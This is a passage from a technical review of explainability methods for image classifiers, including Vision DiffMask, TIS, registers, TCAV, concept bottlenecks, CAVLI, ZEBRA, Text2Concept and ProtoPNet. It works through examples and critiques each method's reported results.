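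D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c y_c ln(y_c/ŷ_c), which is zero when the original probabilities y and the new ones ŷ are identical. If the network gives "husky" 0.73 and "wolf" 0.27, a masked image with 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.04, which is within the limit of 0.1, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 exceeds it at 0.11. To enforce the limit, the program multiplies any excess by a weight λ and adds the result to the number of visible patches. The weight rises while the divergence is above the limit and falls while it is below.

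Training failed to converge from some random starting points, and if λ falls to zero, the best solution is to hide the entire image. Training took 10 hours on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. The trained gates can then explain a new image without the separate search that I-GOS needs.

Nalmpantis and colleagues tested faithfulness by training a transformer to count red squares in a 3-by-3 grid whose other squares had six different colours. The model reached 100% accuracy. They reasoned that the model needed to use either all the red squares or all the others, so a faithful map should mark exactly one of these two sets. In their pictures, Vision DiffMask did so consistently, while rollout, Grad-CAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues sometimes failed. They give no score for this test.

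The task is a good idea, but its answer key describes what is enough to solve the puzzle, and the network may use more. A transformer, for example, could count by combining information from all nine squares. The key also depends on the replacement b. If the network treats b as red, replacing the red squares leaves the count unchanged, and the map marks the others. If the network treats b as any other colour, the map has to mark the red squares. The same network could therefore get two opposite maps that both pass.

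On CIFAR-10 they removed patches in order of importance, as Chefer and colleagues had done with pixels. These are the areas under the accuracy curve:

| Removed first | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Rollout | Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Most important (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Vision DiffMask is best at finding patches that don't matter, which is what its training rewards. It is worse at finding the most important patches, because it marks whole objects at nearly full strength and hardly ranks the patches within them. The paper shows only example pictures for ImageNet. The method preserves the probabilities of all classes, so it may keep the rider in a photograph of a horse.

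### Dropping tokens instead of painting over pixels

Vision DiffMask still replaces hidden patches with something else, although a transformer doesn't need a replacement because its layers accept any number of tokens. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) had already used this property to remove image regions. Its method adds a positional encoding to each patch, then deletes the tokens of the unwanted patches before the first attention layer.

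Englebert, Stassin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, an ICCV workshop paper, built a heatmap method on it, Transformer Input Sampling (TIS):

1. Run the transformer on the photograph and collect the values of all 196 patch tokens in every layer. Each of the thousands of channels forms a small map over the patches.
2. Group similar maps with k-means to obtain 1,024 average maps.
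3. For each average map, keep the 98 patches with the highest values and drop the other 98.
4. Run the transformer on the remaining tokens and record the probability of the class.
5. Score each patch by the average probability over all the runs that included it.

The last step uses the same calculation as RISE, and the idea of taking masks from the network's own activations comes from Score-CAM. TIS produces no grey or black areas that might resemble another class, although half a photograph is still an unusual input. Each run also takes less compute because there are fewer tokens, and Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 masks.

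They compared TIS with ten other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the results for the base vision transformer:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, mean colour | Insertion minus deletion, blur | Highest point on the object | Change under small alterations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.823 | 0.156 |
| RISE | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.753 | 0.009 |
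| Chefer and colleagues, first method | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.768 | 0.752 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.633 | 0.891 |
| Rollout | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.127 | 0.144 |

A random order of pixels would give equal insertion and deletion scores on average, so a difference of 0.02 means that rollout was hardly better than chance. TIS leads with mean-colour fill, but integrated gradients is well ahead with blur, so the choice of fill changes the ranking here too. TIS also does not work directly on transformers that merge patches between layers, such as Swin.

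The network classified a photograph of a kite (the bird of prey) as a bald eagle with a probability of 0.998. The TIS map for "bald eagle" marked the bird, and the map for "kite" marked the background. Englebert and colleagues take this as proof that the method is class-specific. A simpler explanation is that class probabilities must sum to one, so removing the bird can raise the tiny probability of "kite" even if the network detects nothing kite-like in the background. When Englebert and colleagues used the scores before conversion to probabilities, the map for "kite" marked the bird, but maps for different classes became more alike.

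### A comparison on chest X-rays

In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, also from XAI4CV 2023, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) compared three explanation methods on a base vision transformer. They trained it on a collection of 33,920 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other lung infections and healthy lungs. It classified 95.4% of the test images correctly, and they explained its predictions for 300 of those images, 100 from each class.

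The methods were LIME, rollout and the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues, which they call TransLRP. They measured faithfulness by removing sets of features and correlating the network's output with the importance the heatmap gave those features. Sensitivity is the average change in the heatmap after tiny changes to the image, and complexity is the share of the map above a threshold. The table gives means and standard deviations:

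| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 ± 0.13 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.12 |
| TransLRP | 0.16 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.16 |

TransLRP ranks first for faithfulness and, narrowly, for sensitivity. With 300 images the averages are fairly precise, so its lead in faithfulness is probably not due to chance. But a correlation of 0.16 is weak, and the scores vary so widely that the ranking is a poor guide to any single X-ray. For COVID-19, presumably the class where such a system would matter most, TransLRP averaged only 0.07, against 0.22 for healthy lungs.

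Rollout's score is even weaker than it looks. Because its map is the same for every class, Komorowski and colleagues ignored the sign of its correlations. Correlations scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13 would then produce the table's mean of 0.10 and spread of 0.08. The complexity scores also depend on choices about how the maps are made. LIME's maps consisted of two superpixels. Averaging the heads, as Abnar and Zuidema did, made rollout highlight nearly the whole X-ray, with a complexity of 0.93. Komorowski and colleagues instead took the maximum over heads and discarded the lowest 99% of the values.

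The two 2023 workshop papers report conflicting results on the stability of TransLRP. In one, it was the most stable method on X-rays. In the other, Englebert and colleagues found that its maps on ImageNet were about five times as sensitive as rollout's. They measured the largest change, rather than the average, over ten altered copies, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tokens that no longer describe their patch

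Attention maps in many transformers have a few intense spots on empty background, such as a clear sky, which is another reason to distrust them. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced the spots to tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as those of other tokens. In DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, these tokens made up 2.37% of the total. They appeared from about layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

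Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the long tokens contain. The classifiers recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long tokens were much better for identifying the subject of the whole image. In a test on types of car, classifiers were 85.2% accurate with one long token and 10.8% accurate with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network repurposes tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the entire image.

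A bright spot on the sky correctly shows that the class token draws on the token at that position. Placing the spot on the photograph is misleading, however, because that token no longer describes the sky. Rollout multiplies the same attention weights, so it probably has the same problem. It is less clear how much the problem affects the method of Chefer and colleagues, because Darcet and colleagues tested attention maps, not relevance maps. TIS is partly protected because it measures what happens when a patch is missing from the input, but it takes its masks from the affected tokens.

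The remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. Networks trained with them no longer produced long patch tokens, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. Cleaner maps didn't always help an algorithm that finds objects from the network's features. On one dataset, registers raised its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

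*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids the retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines the problem in other architectures. It defines outliers as the longest 2% of tokens in each model, so every model has some, and counting them cannot by itself show whether a model has the problem.

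### Newer relevance rules, and medical tests in 2025

Work on relevance has moved towards covering every operation in a transformer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied relevance rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the small networks between them. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced rules specifically for attention layers and reports that the method was more faithful than its competitors on three language models and on vision transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds relevance for the position codes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the individual operations that the software records during a forward pass, so users need not adapt the method to each new architecture.

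These rules conserve total relevance, but they don't ensure that a patch's relevance matches the effect of removing it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) covers cases where the two disagree. Rollout also remains in use, and *GMAR* (2025) adds gradients to it to weight the attention heads instead of counting them all equally.

Studies on medical images have not established a best method. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, tested attention maps on images of colon polyps, breast tumours, inflamed oesophaguses and broken bones, and found that the maps' usefulness depended on the context and might be limited. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient version of rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound.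 Grad-CAM gave the most faithful maps when the transformer was DINO, which preceded DINOv2 and does not have the long tokens. Grad-CAM had been among the worst methods in the tests by Chefer and colleagues, who used a different transformer and applied Grad-CAM to its last attention layer.

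## Explanations in terms of human concepts, 2019 to 2023

A heatmap that marks the husky's flank shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is the grey colour, the texture of the fur or the curve of the back, because all three occupy the same pixels. The map also describes only one photograph, not huskies in general.

In concept-based methods, a person first chooses a concept, such as "snow" or "striped", and the method then measures how much the network's prediction of a class depends on it.

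### TCAV step by step

Much of this work builds on TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It works on a finished network:

1. Collect images that show the concept, and a set of random images.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector v has length 1, stands at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.
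4. For every image x of the class, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network up to the class score before conversion to a probability.
5. Count the images for which S(x) is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

Imagine a layer with two units. Photographs of snow cluster around the activations (6, 4) and random photographs around (2, 1), with the same spread in every direction. The best boundary crosses the line between the two centres at right angles, so the concept vector is (4, 3) scaled to length 1, or (0.8, 0.6). Five husky photographs might then give these results:

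| Husky photograph | Gradient of the husky score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.12 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.5) | −0.14 |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.78 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the signs, so photograph 3 contributes as much as photograph 1. A high score means that snow raises the network's output for "husky" in most photographs, but it doesn't measure how large the increase is.

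The count is informative only if non-linear steps follow the layer. ResNet-50 has only linear steps between its last feature maps and its class scores, so the gradient is the same for every photograph and any single concept vector scores either 0 or 1.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They halve the usual 5% threshold to allow for two hypotheses, which means that with five runs t has to exceed about 3.5. Suppose five runs for snow, on a larger set of husky photographs, score 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.032, so t is 0.3/0.032, or about 9.5, and snow passes. A meaningless concept might score 1.0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Its average of 0.64 is also above 0.5, but the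 standard error is 0.163 and t is only 0.9, so it fails.

With 500 runs, the test is very sensitive. If scores vary by 0.15 from run to run, a concept with an average score of 0.52 passes easily, even though it hardly matters to the class.

### What TCAV found

In two Google networks, TCAV linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test removed it.

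Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. The captions named the right class more reliably for some networks than for others. They then measured accuracy on photographs without captions, because a network that stays accurate must be using the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, the networks differed in how much they used the caption, and the TCAV scores reflected those differences.

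Fifty people then looked at heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for two of these networks, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They ranked the two correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is striking evidence against reading heatmaps by eye, but the comparison with TCAV is not quite fair, because the participants did not have to interpret TCAV scores and the researchers had already given TCAV the two concepts to compare.

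TCAV scores can point to possible causes of a network's errors. In one medical test, a network graded eye scans for diabetic damage from 0 to 4, and TCAV found that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

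### The example images, and concepts that are hard to learn

A concept vector represents whatever distinguishes the example images from the random ones. If the snow photographs come from a search engine, many will also show ski slopes under a blue sky, and the vector may partly represent "bright outdoor scene". For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. The significance test cannot detect this problem because it varies the random images but keeps the same concept images. A single direction is also a poor summary if the examples form separate clusters, such as snow on the ground and snow in the air.

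Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found that the choice of dataset strongly affected explanations from several concept-based methods. They also argued that a network is unlikely to recognise an easy class through harder concepts, so an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. One explanation of the class "bathroom", for example, used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder for a model to learn than "bathroom" itself.

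That condition seems too strict. If five independent detectors each identify the right room 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 94% of the time, so a class can be easier to recognise than any of its parts. Still, a concept that a model can barely detect is a weak basis for an explanation, and checking for this takes little extra work because TCAV already trains a classifier for each concept.

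Automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, removes the need to choose concepts. It cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations and tests each group with TCAV. For huskies, the groups might be muzzles, fur and snow. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), a network still recognised the right class in images stitched together from such groups. This suggests that the groups contain enough evidence for the class, though stitched images are unusual inputs.

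ACE puts each image segment in a single group, even if it shows both fur and snow, and discards segments that fit no group. *CRAFT*, from the main CVPR conference of 2023, replaces this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each piece of an image as a sum of several concepts in different amounts. Its explanations helped people in two of three test scenarios. With both methods, a person still has to look at the pieces and name what they share, as with the images that excite a single unit.

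### SIAM and concept bottlenecks

TCAV analyses a network that has already been trained, whereas concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, make the concepts part of the network's computation. The network first predicts a list of labelled concepts, then computes the class from those predictions alone, often as a weighted sum. A user can see how much each concept contributed, and can correct a wrongly predicted concept to see whether the predicted class changes.

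Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019) had presented a similar design at an ICCV workshop, in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*. Their network, SIAM, rates how scenic a landscape photograph is. A ResNet-50 produces one map for each of 33 attributes, such as "ocean" or "farming", and the network combines them linearly:

y = b + Σ_i w_i Σ_cells T^i A^i

A^i is the map for attribute i, T^i is a learned template of position weights, and w_i is the attribute's weight. If the ocean map is 2 in three cells and 0 elsewhere, the template is 0.1 in those three cells, and the attribute's weight is 1.5, then the ocean adds 1.5 × 0.1 × (3 × 2) = 0.9 to the rating. The explanation therefore shows which attributes the network detected, where it detected them, and how much each added to the rating.

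No dataset had labels for both tasks, so Marcos and colleagues alternated between two. They took 150,000 British landscape photographs with ratings from the public, and 11,414 photographs with attribute labels. These are the results on the test images:

| | Error in the rating (lower is better) | Rank correlation with the public | Average precision for attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.987 | 0.640 | – |
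| SIAM, attribute maps fixed first | 1.24 | 0.496 | 0.331 |
| SIAM, both tasks together | 1.01 | 0.607 | 0.418 |

The final version is almost as accurate as an ordinary network, a good result for so narrow a bottleneck. The maps' values contain all the information used, as claimed, but the maps' names may not describe all of it. An average precision of 0.418 means that the attribute predictions are often wrong. The scenic photographs have no attribute labels, so nothing directly stops the "ocean" map from also responding to some other scenic feature in them. Joint training may have closed the gap in the ratings partly by improving the attributes and partly by letting the maps pick up such additional features. Marcos and colleagues labelled 90 of the scenic photographs to check the attributes, a sensible test but a small one for 33 attributes.

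Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. For example, a network's bottleneck might contain only the concept "snow", with a score of 0.9 for huskies in snow and 0.8 for wolves in snow. Both scores correctly indicate snow. But a final layer that computes 20 × snow − 17 gives the husky 1 and the wolf −1, so it uses the snow score to distinguish the animals. The user reads that the network chose "husky" because of the snow, although the scores differed because of the animals.

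Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. A model whose bottleneck contained only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" could still classify the other digits as odd or even with better-than-chance accuracy. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 stops the leak in the snow example, but it usually lowers accuracy, and it makes uncertain concepts look certain.

### CAVLI: concepts for a single photograph

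A TCAV score describes a whole class. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines TCAV with LIME to explain individual photographs. CVF lists the four-page paper under XAI4CV 2023, along with ZEBRA and Text2Concept.

CAVLI first runs LIME, which fits a linear model to partly hidden copies of the photograph and gives each superpixel a weight for its effect on the class. A second linear fit to the same copies gives each superpixel a weight for its effect on S(x), the sensitivity from TCAV. The concept dependency score is the correlation between the two sets of weights, multiplied by S(x) for the whole photograph. The idea is that a decision depends on stripes if the regions that matter for "zebra" are also the ones the network associates with stripes.

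Shukla and colleagues compared the average score with TCAV on zebra photographs from ImageNet. Each cell gives CAVLI's score followed by TCAV's:

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.17 / 0.78 | 0.23 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Grassland | 0.26 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.71 |
| Indoor | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.48 | −0.13 / 0.43 |
| Horse | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

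The CAVLI paper concludes that CAVLI and TCAV scores follow a similar pattern, and its text names stripes as the top concept for GoogLeNet and ResNet. In the reported scores, however, CAVLI ranks grassland first for both of those networks and stripes first only for Inception, while TCAV ranks stripes first for all three. Agreement with TCAV would be modest evidence in any case, because CAVLI uses the same concept vectors.

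They also trained a smile classifier on a set of faces in which smiling was correlated with being female. The average score was highest for smiling women, at 0.013, and lowest for smiling men, at 0.004. This order is consistent with the bias in the training set, but both values are tiny compared with those for zebras, and without a measure of spread it is hard to know whether the difference is meaningful.

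A deeper problem with the formula is that S(x) measures how the class score would respond to more of the concept, not how much of the concept the photograph contains. A region without stripes can raise this sensitivity, so the concept heatmap may not show where the network detects stripes. And if the correlation and S(x) are both negative, their product is positive, which suggests dependence on the concept even though both factors indicate the opposite.

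*Visual-TCAV* (2024) pursues the same goal with a separate map of where the network detects the concept and an estimate of how much the concept contributed to the class. In a test with known answers, the method found the most important concept for every network. It cannot show that the tested concepts are all the ones the network uses, because the contributions do not add up to the class score.

### ZEBRA: what makes an image unusual

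*ZEBRA* (Madeira, Carreiro and colleagues, 2023) explains why an image stands out from the rest of a dataset. It describes each image with 152 measurements of texture, colour and geometry. For each measurement, it estimates how common every value is across the whole dataset and converts this into a rarity score from 0 to 100. It then combines the scores for each concept, giving the rarest measurements the most weight, and shows the user a card with a label such as "rare texture".

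The demonstration mixed 290 horses with 10 zebras. At a threshold of 60, ZEBRA's rarity score found all ten zebras and a standard outlier detector found five. The reported F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, were 74% and 62.5%. These imply that ZEBRA flagged 17 images, including seven horses, and the detector flagged six, including one horse. The two methods use different scales, and a threshold of 60 was much looser for ZEBRA, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

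Madeira and colleagues also applied the method to about 33,000 cell nuclei from cervical smears, after mapping the measurements to criteria doctors use, such as an enlarged nucleus. They had no expert to check the cards and judged them by eye.

ZEBRA's measurements come from a fixed library of formulas, not from a recognition network, so a card can describe a photograph correctly without explaining why a network misclassified it. The method can weight the measurements to imitate a particular outlier detector, but it then explains the imitation rather than the detector. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*, from the 2024 CVPR workshops, comes closer to explaining a network. It finds concepts in the network's activations and compares each prediction with typical ones, so it can flag a husky that the network recognised in an unusual way.

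### Text2Concept: vectors from words

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, do without example images for each concept. They use CLIP, whose image and text encoders share one space, so that the text "in a tree" lies close to photographs of animals in trees. An ordinary recognition network has no such connection to language. The method learns one by passing the ImageNet training images through both networks and fitting a linear map W and a constant b that minimise the average of

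‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

where f(x) is the ordinary network's vector for image x and g(x) is CLIP's. After that, a user can type any concept. CLIP turns it into a vector, averaged over phrasings such as "a photo of…", and the cosine of the angle between this vector and the mapped image measures how strongly the image shows the concept.

A linear map worked surprisingly well even between networks of very different designs. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels could sort its photographs into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy when given only the category names. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, a longer paper from the same year, Moayeri and colleagues also worked in the other direction, translating the class vectors of three networks into short texts. People judged that more than 92% of these texts described the right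 class.

The method also produces a concept bottleneck without concept labels. Moayeri and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compute each image's similarity to 28 attributes, then trained a linear layer to predict one of ten classes from these similarities. Its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attributes. But the similarities were much worse at predicting the attributes themselves. When one image had an attribute and another did not, the first had the higher similarity to that attribute about 80% of the time.

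This combination suggests leakage, although the paper does not discuss it. Similarities that often get the attributes wrong should not give nearly the same accuracy as perfect labels unless they also carry information about the class. For instance, the similarity to "wings" may be high for every aeroplane, whether or not its wings are visible.

A high similarity also shows only that a linear map can recover the concept from the network's features, not that the network uses the concept to classify. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023), from the main CVPR conference, tests for such use more directly. It maps an image's features into CLIP's space, shifts them along a direction taken from text, maps them back and runs the rest of the classifier on the result. If a shift towards "snow" raises the husky score, the classifier responds to snow,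 provided the two maps change nothing else.

Other researchers still use example images but generate them with a text-to-image model, as in *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* at CVPR 2025. This saves time, but images generated to show snow may also tend to include blue skies. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) therefore compares the activations and explanations that generated examples produce with those from real ones.

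### Skin lesions, and fewer concepts per image

Dermatologists already diagnose skin lesions using checklists of visible signs, so concept bottleneck models suit the field. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) presented such a model at SAIAD, a CVPR workshop on safe AI, in *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion Diagnosis*. The model restricts the network to the lesion, so surrounding skin cannot serve as evidence, and adds a term to the training loss that encourages regions marked for the same concept to look alike across images. For each diagnosis, it shows how much each concept contributed and maps where the concept appears.

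The paper reports better classification than both ordinary networks and earlier concept models. Masking removes one kind of shortcut, such as a ruler beside the lesion. The coherence term less clearly improves faithfulness, because consistent regions are easier to understand but may consistently show something other than the named sign. Labelling concepts in skin images also requires specialists. In *Towards Concept-based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis using Vision-Language Models* (2023), the same group adapted CLIP to reduce the number of labelled images required.

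A concept bottleneck that takes its concepts from text can have hundreds or thousands of them, but few people can follow a prediction explained as a sum of a thousand terms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 participants on Mechanical Turk and put the practical limit at about 32 concepts.

Marcos, who helped design SIAM, tackled the problem with Panousis and Ienco at an ICCV workshop in 2023, using sparse linear concept discovery. Their model computes CLIP's similarity between the image and every concept on a long list, then gives each concept a gate that is either open or closed. A small trained layer sets the probability that each gate is open for that image, and the training loss penalises open gates. The final linear layer adds up only the concepts whose gates are open. For the husky photograph, the model might use "thick fur", "pointed ears" and "snow", none of which it would use for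 a school bus. They report higher accuracy than recent bottleneck models while using few concepts per image.

This makes an explanation short enough to read, but it does not stop leakage. The similarities that pass the gates are still exact decimal numbers, which can carry information, and so can the pattern of open gates. In the extreme case, a network could open the gate for "pointed ears" only for huskies, whatever the ears look like.

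### Two approaches at XAI4CV in 2026

The programme for the fifth XAI4CV workshop (CVPR, 2026) includes two papers that address these objections in different ways. FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, addresses the concern that concept explanations added after training may not match the network. It presents a network designed so that each concept's contribution to a class score can be calculated exactly and the concept can be traced back to the pixels that produced it. The network learns its concepts from data and shares them across classes, so it isn't trained to match a list of named concepts whose scores could also carry other information.

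That shows how much a concept contributes, but people still have to decide what it means. FaCT also includes a score, computed with another vision network, for whether a concept marks similar things in different images. A concept that always marks huskies on snow would score as consistent, but the score wouldn't help a person decide whether to call it "husky" or "snow".

Kulkarni and colleagues start instead with a sparse autoencoder. Its features often don't include the concept a user cares about, and many are hard to interpret or have little effect when changed. Their concept-bottleneck sparse autoencoder removes the least useful features and adds a small bottleneck for concepts that the user names. Users can test directly whether one of these concepts matters by changing it and watching the output. The accuracy of each name still depends on how well training tied it to the right images,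 and TCAV has the same difficulty with its examples.

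## Classifiers that compare images with learned parts, 2023

A prototype classifier compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. It explains its answer by showing the user the closest matches instead of named concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the best-known design, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), on 200 species of bird. Like a concept bottleneck model, ProtoPNet calculates its class scores only from intermediate scores, but no one has to choose or label what those scores stand for.

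### From patches to a class score

An ordinary convolutional network, with two small layers added on top, turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a vector z of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. A prototype p is a learned vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance from p to each of the 49 cells and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score:

s(p) = max over cells z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

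The tiny number ε keeps the score finite when a cell matches the prototype exactly. Each species has ten prototypes, for 2,000 in all. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores for each species.

Suppose a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has three patches, each represented by two numbers: the head (0.8, 0.2), the wing (0.3, 0.7) and a branch (0.1, 0.1). The network has three prototypes and classifies images into two species, and ε is 0.0001.

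| Prototype | Vector | Nearest patch | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker, head | (0.9, 0.2) | Head | 0.01 | 4.6 | Red-bellied |
| Red-bellied woodpecker, wing | (0.3, 0.9) | Wing | 0.04 | 3.3 | Red-bellied |
| Downy woodpecker, head | (0.8, 0.6) | Head | 0.16 | 2.0 | Downy |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the red-bellied woodpecker scores 7.9 and the downy woodpecker 2.0. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.997 for the red-bellied woodpecker. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head had a similarity of 6.499 to one prototype and its wing 4.392 to another.

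### Training and projection

The first stage of training adjusts the prototypes and the network beneath them together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. The linear layer's weights are fixed during this stage, at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest.

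At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no corresponding picture. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. The head prototype in the example might move from (0.88, 0.21) to (0.9, 0.2) because a patch in some training photograph has exactly that vector. Finally, training refits the linear layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out species to identify a bird.

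Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct answer unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points, more than the real woodpecker's head and wing contributed together. The proof does not cover closer decisions, so researchers have to measure accuracy after projection.

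### The claim to faithfulness, and the enlarged grid

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods because the network uses its comparisons to classify the image. Multiplying each similarity score by its weight and adding the results gives the class score. But the network compares vectors of 128 numbers, which a user can't read, so the user instead sees a rectangle cut from the new photograph beside one from a training photograph.

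The program draws each rectangle by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to 224 by 224 pixels and finding the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of the values. The box therefore covers at least 5% of the photograph, even if the match depended only on an eye. As with class activation maps, the enlargement can also put the match in the wrong place, so the box may miss the pixels that produced the similarity.

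### The patch-visualisation checks

*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, XAI4CV 2023) tested these pictures for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that uses its similarity scores to follow a decision tree. ProtoTree keeps only the best-matching cell before it enlarges the grid, and it computes similarity as exp(−‖z − p‖²).

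The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree models were trained on CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset that Chen and colleagues had used, and on Stanford Cars. ProtoPNet received bird images cropped to their bounding boxes, while ProtoTree received the full photographs. The ProtoPNets were 71.4% to 75.1% accurate and the ProtoTrees about 83%.

For each match, they blacked out the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph in steps of 0.1%, and measured what fraction of the original similarity remained at the same cell. The average ranges from near 1, when those pixels hardly mattered, to near 0, when the similarity depended on them. They stopped at 2%, about 1,000 pixels or roughly the area of one grid cell, to limit the damage to the picture.

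The enlarged grid competed with two heatmap methods and a random map. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation with an added rule for the similarity layer. The other method was SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. Xu-Darme and colleagues left out guided backpropagation because of its failure in the randomisation tests. Each cell gives the result for the prototype's own training photograph, followed by the result for test photographs:

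| Model, base network and data | Enlarged grid | PRP | SmoothGrad × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG19, birds | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, birds | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
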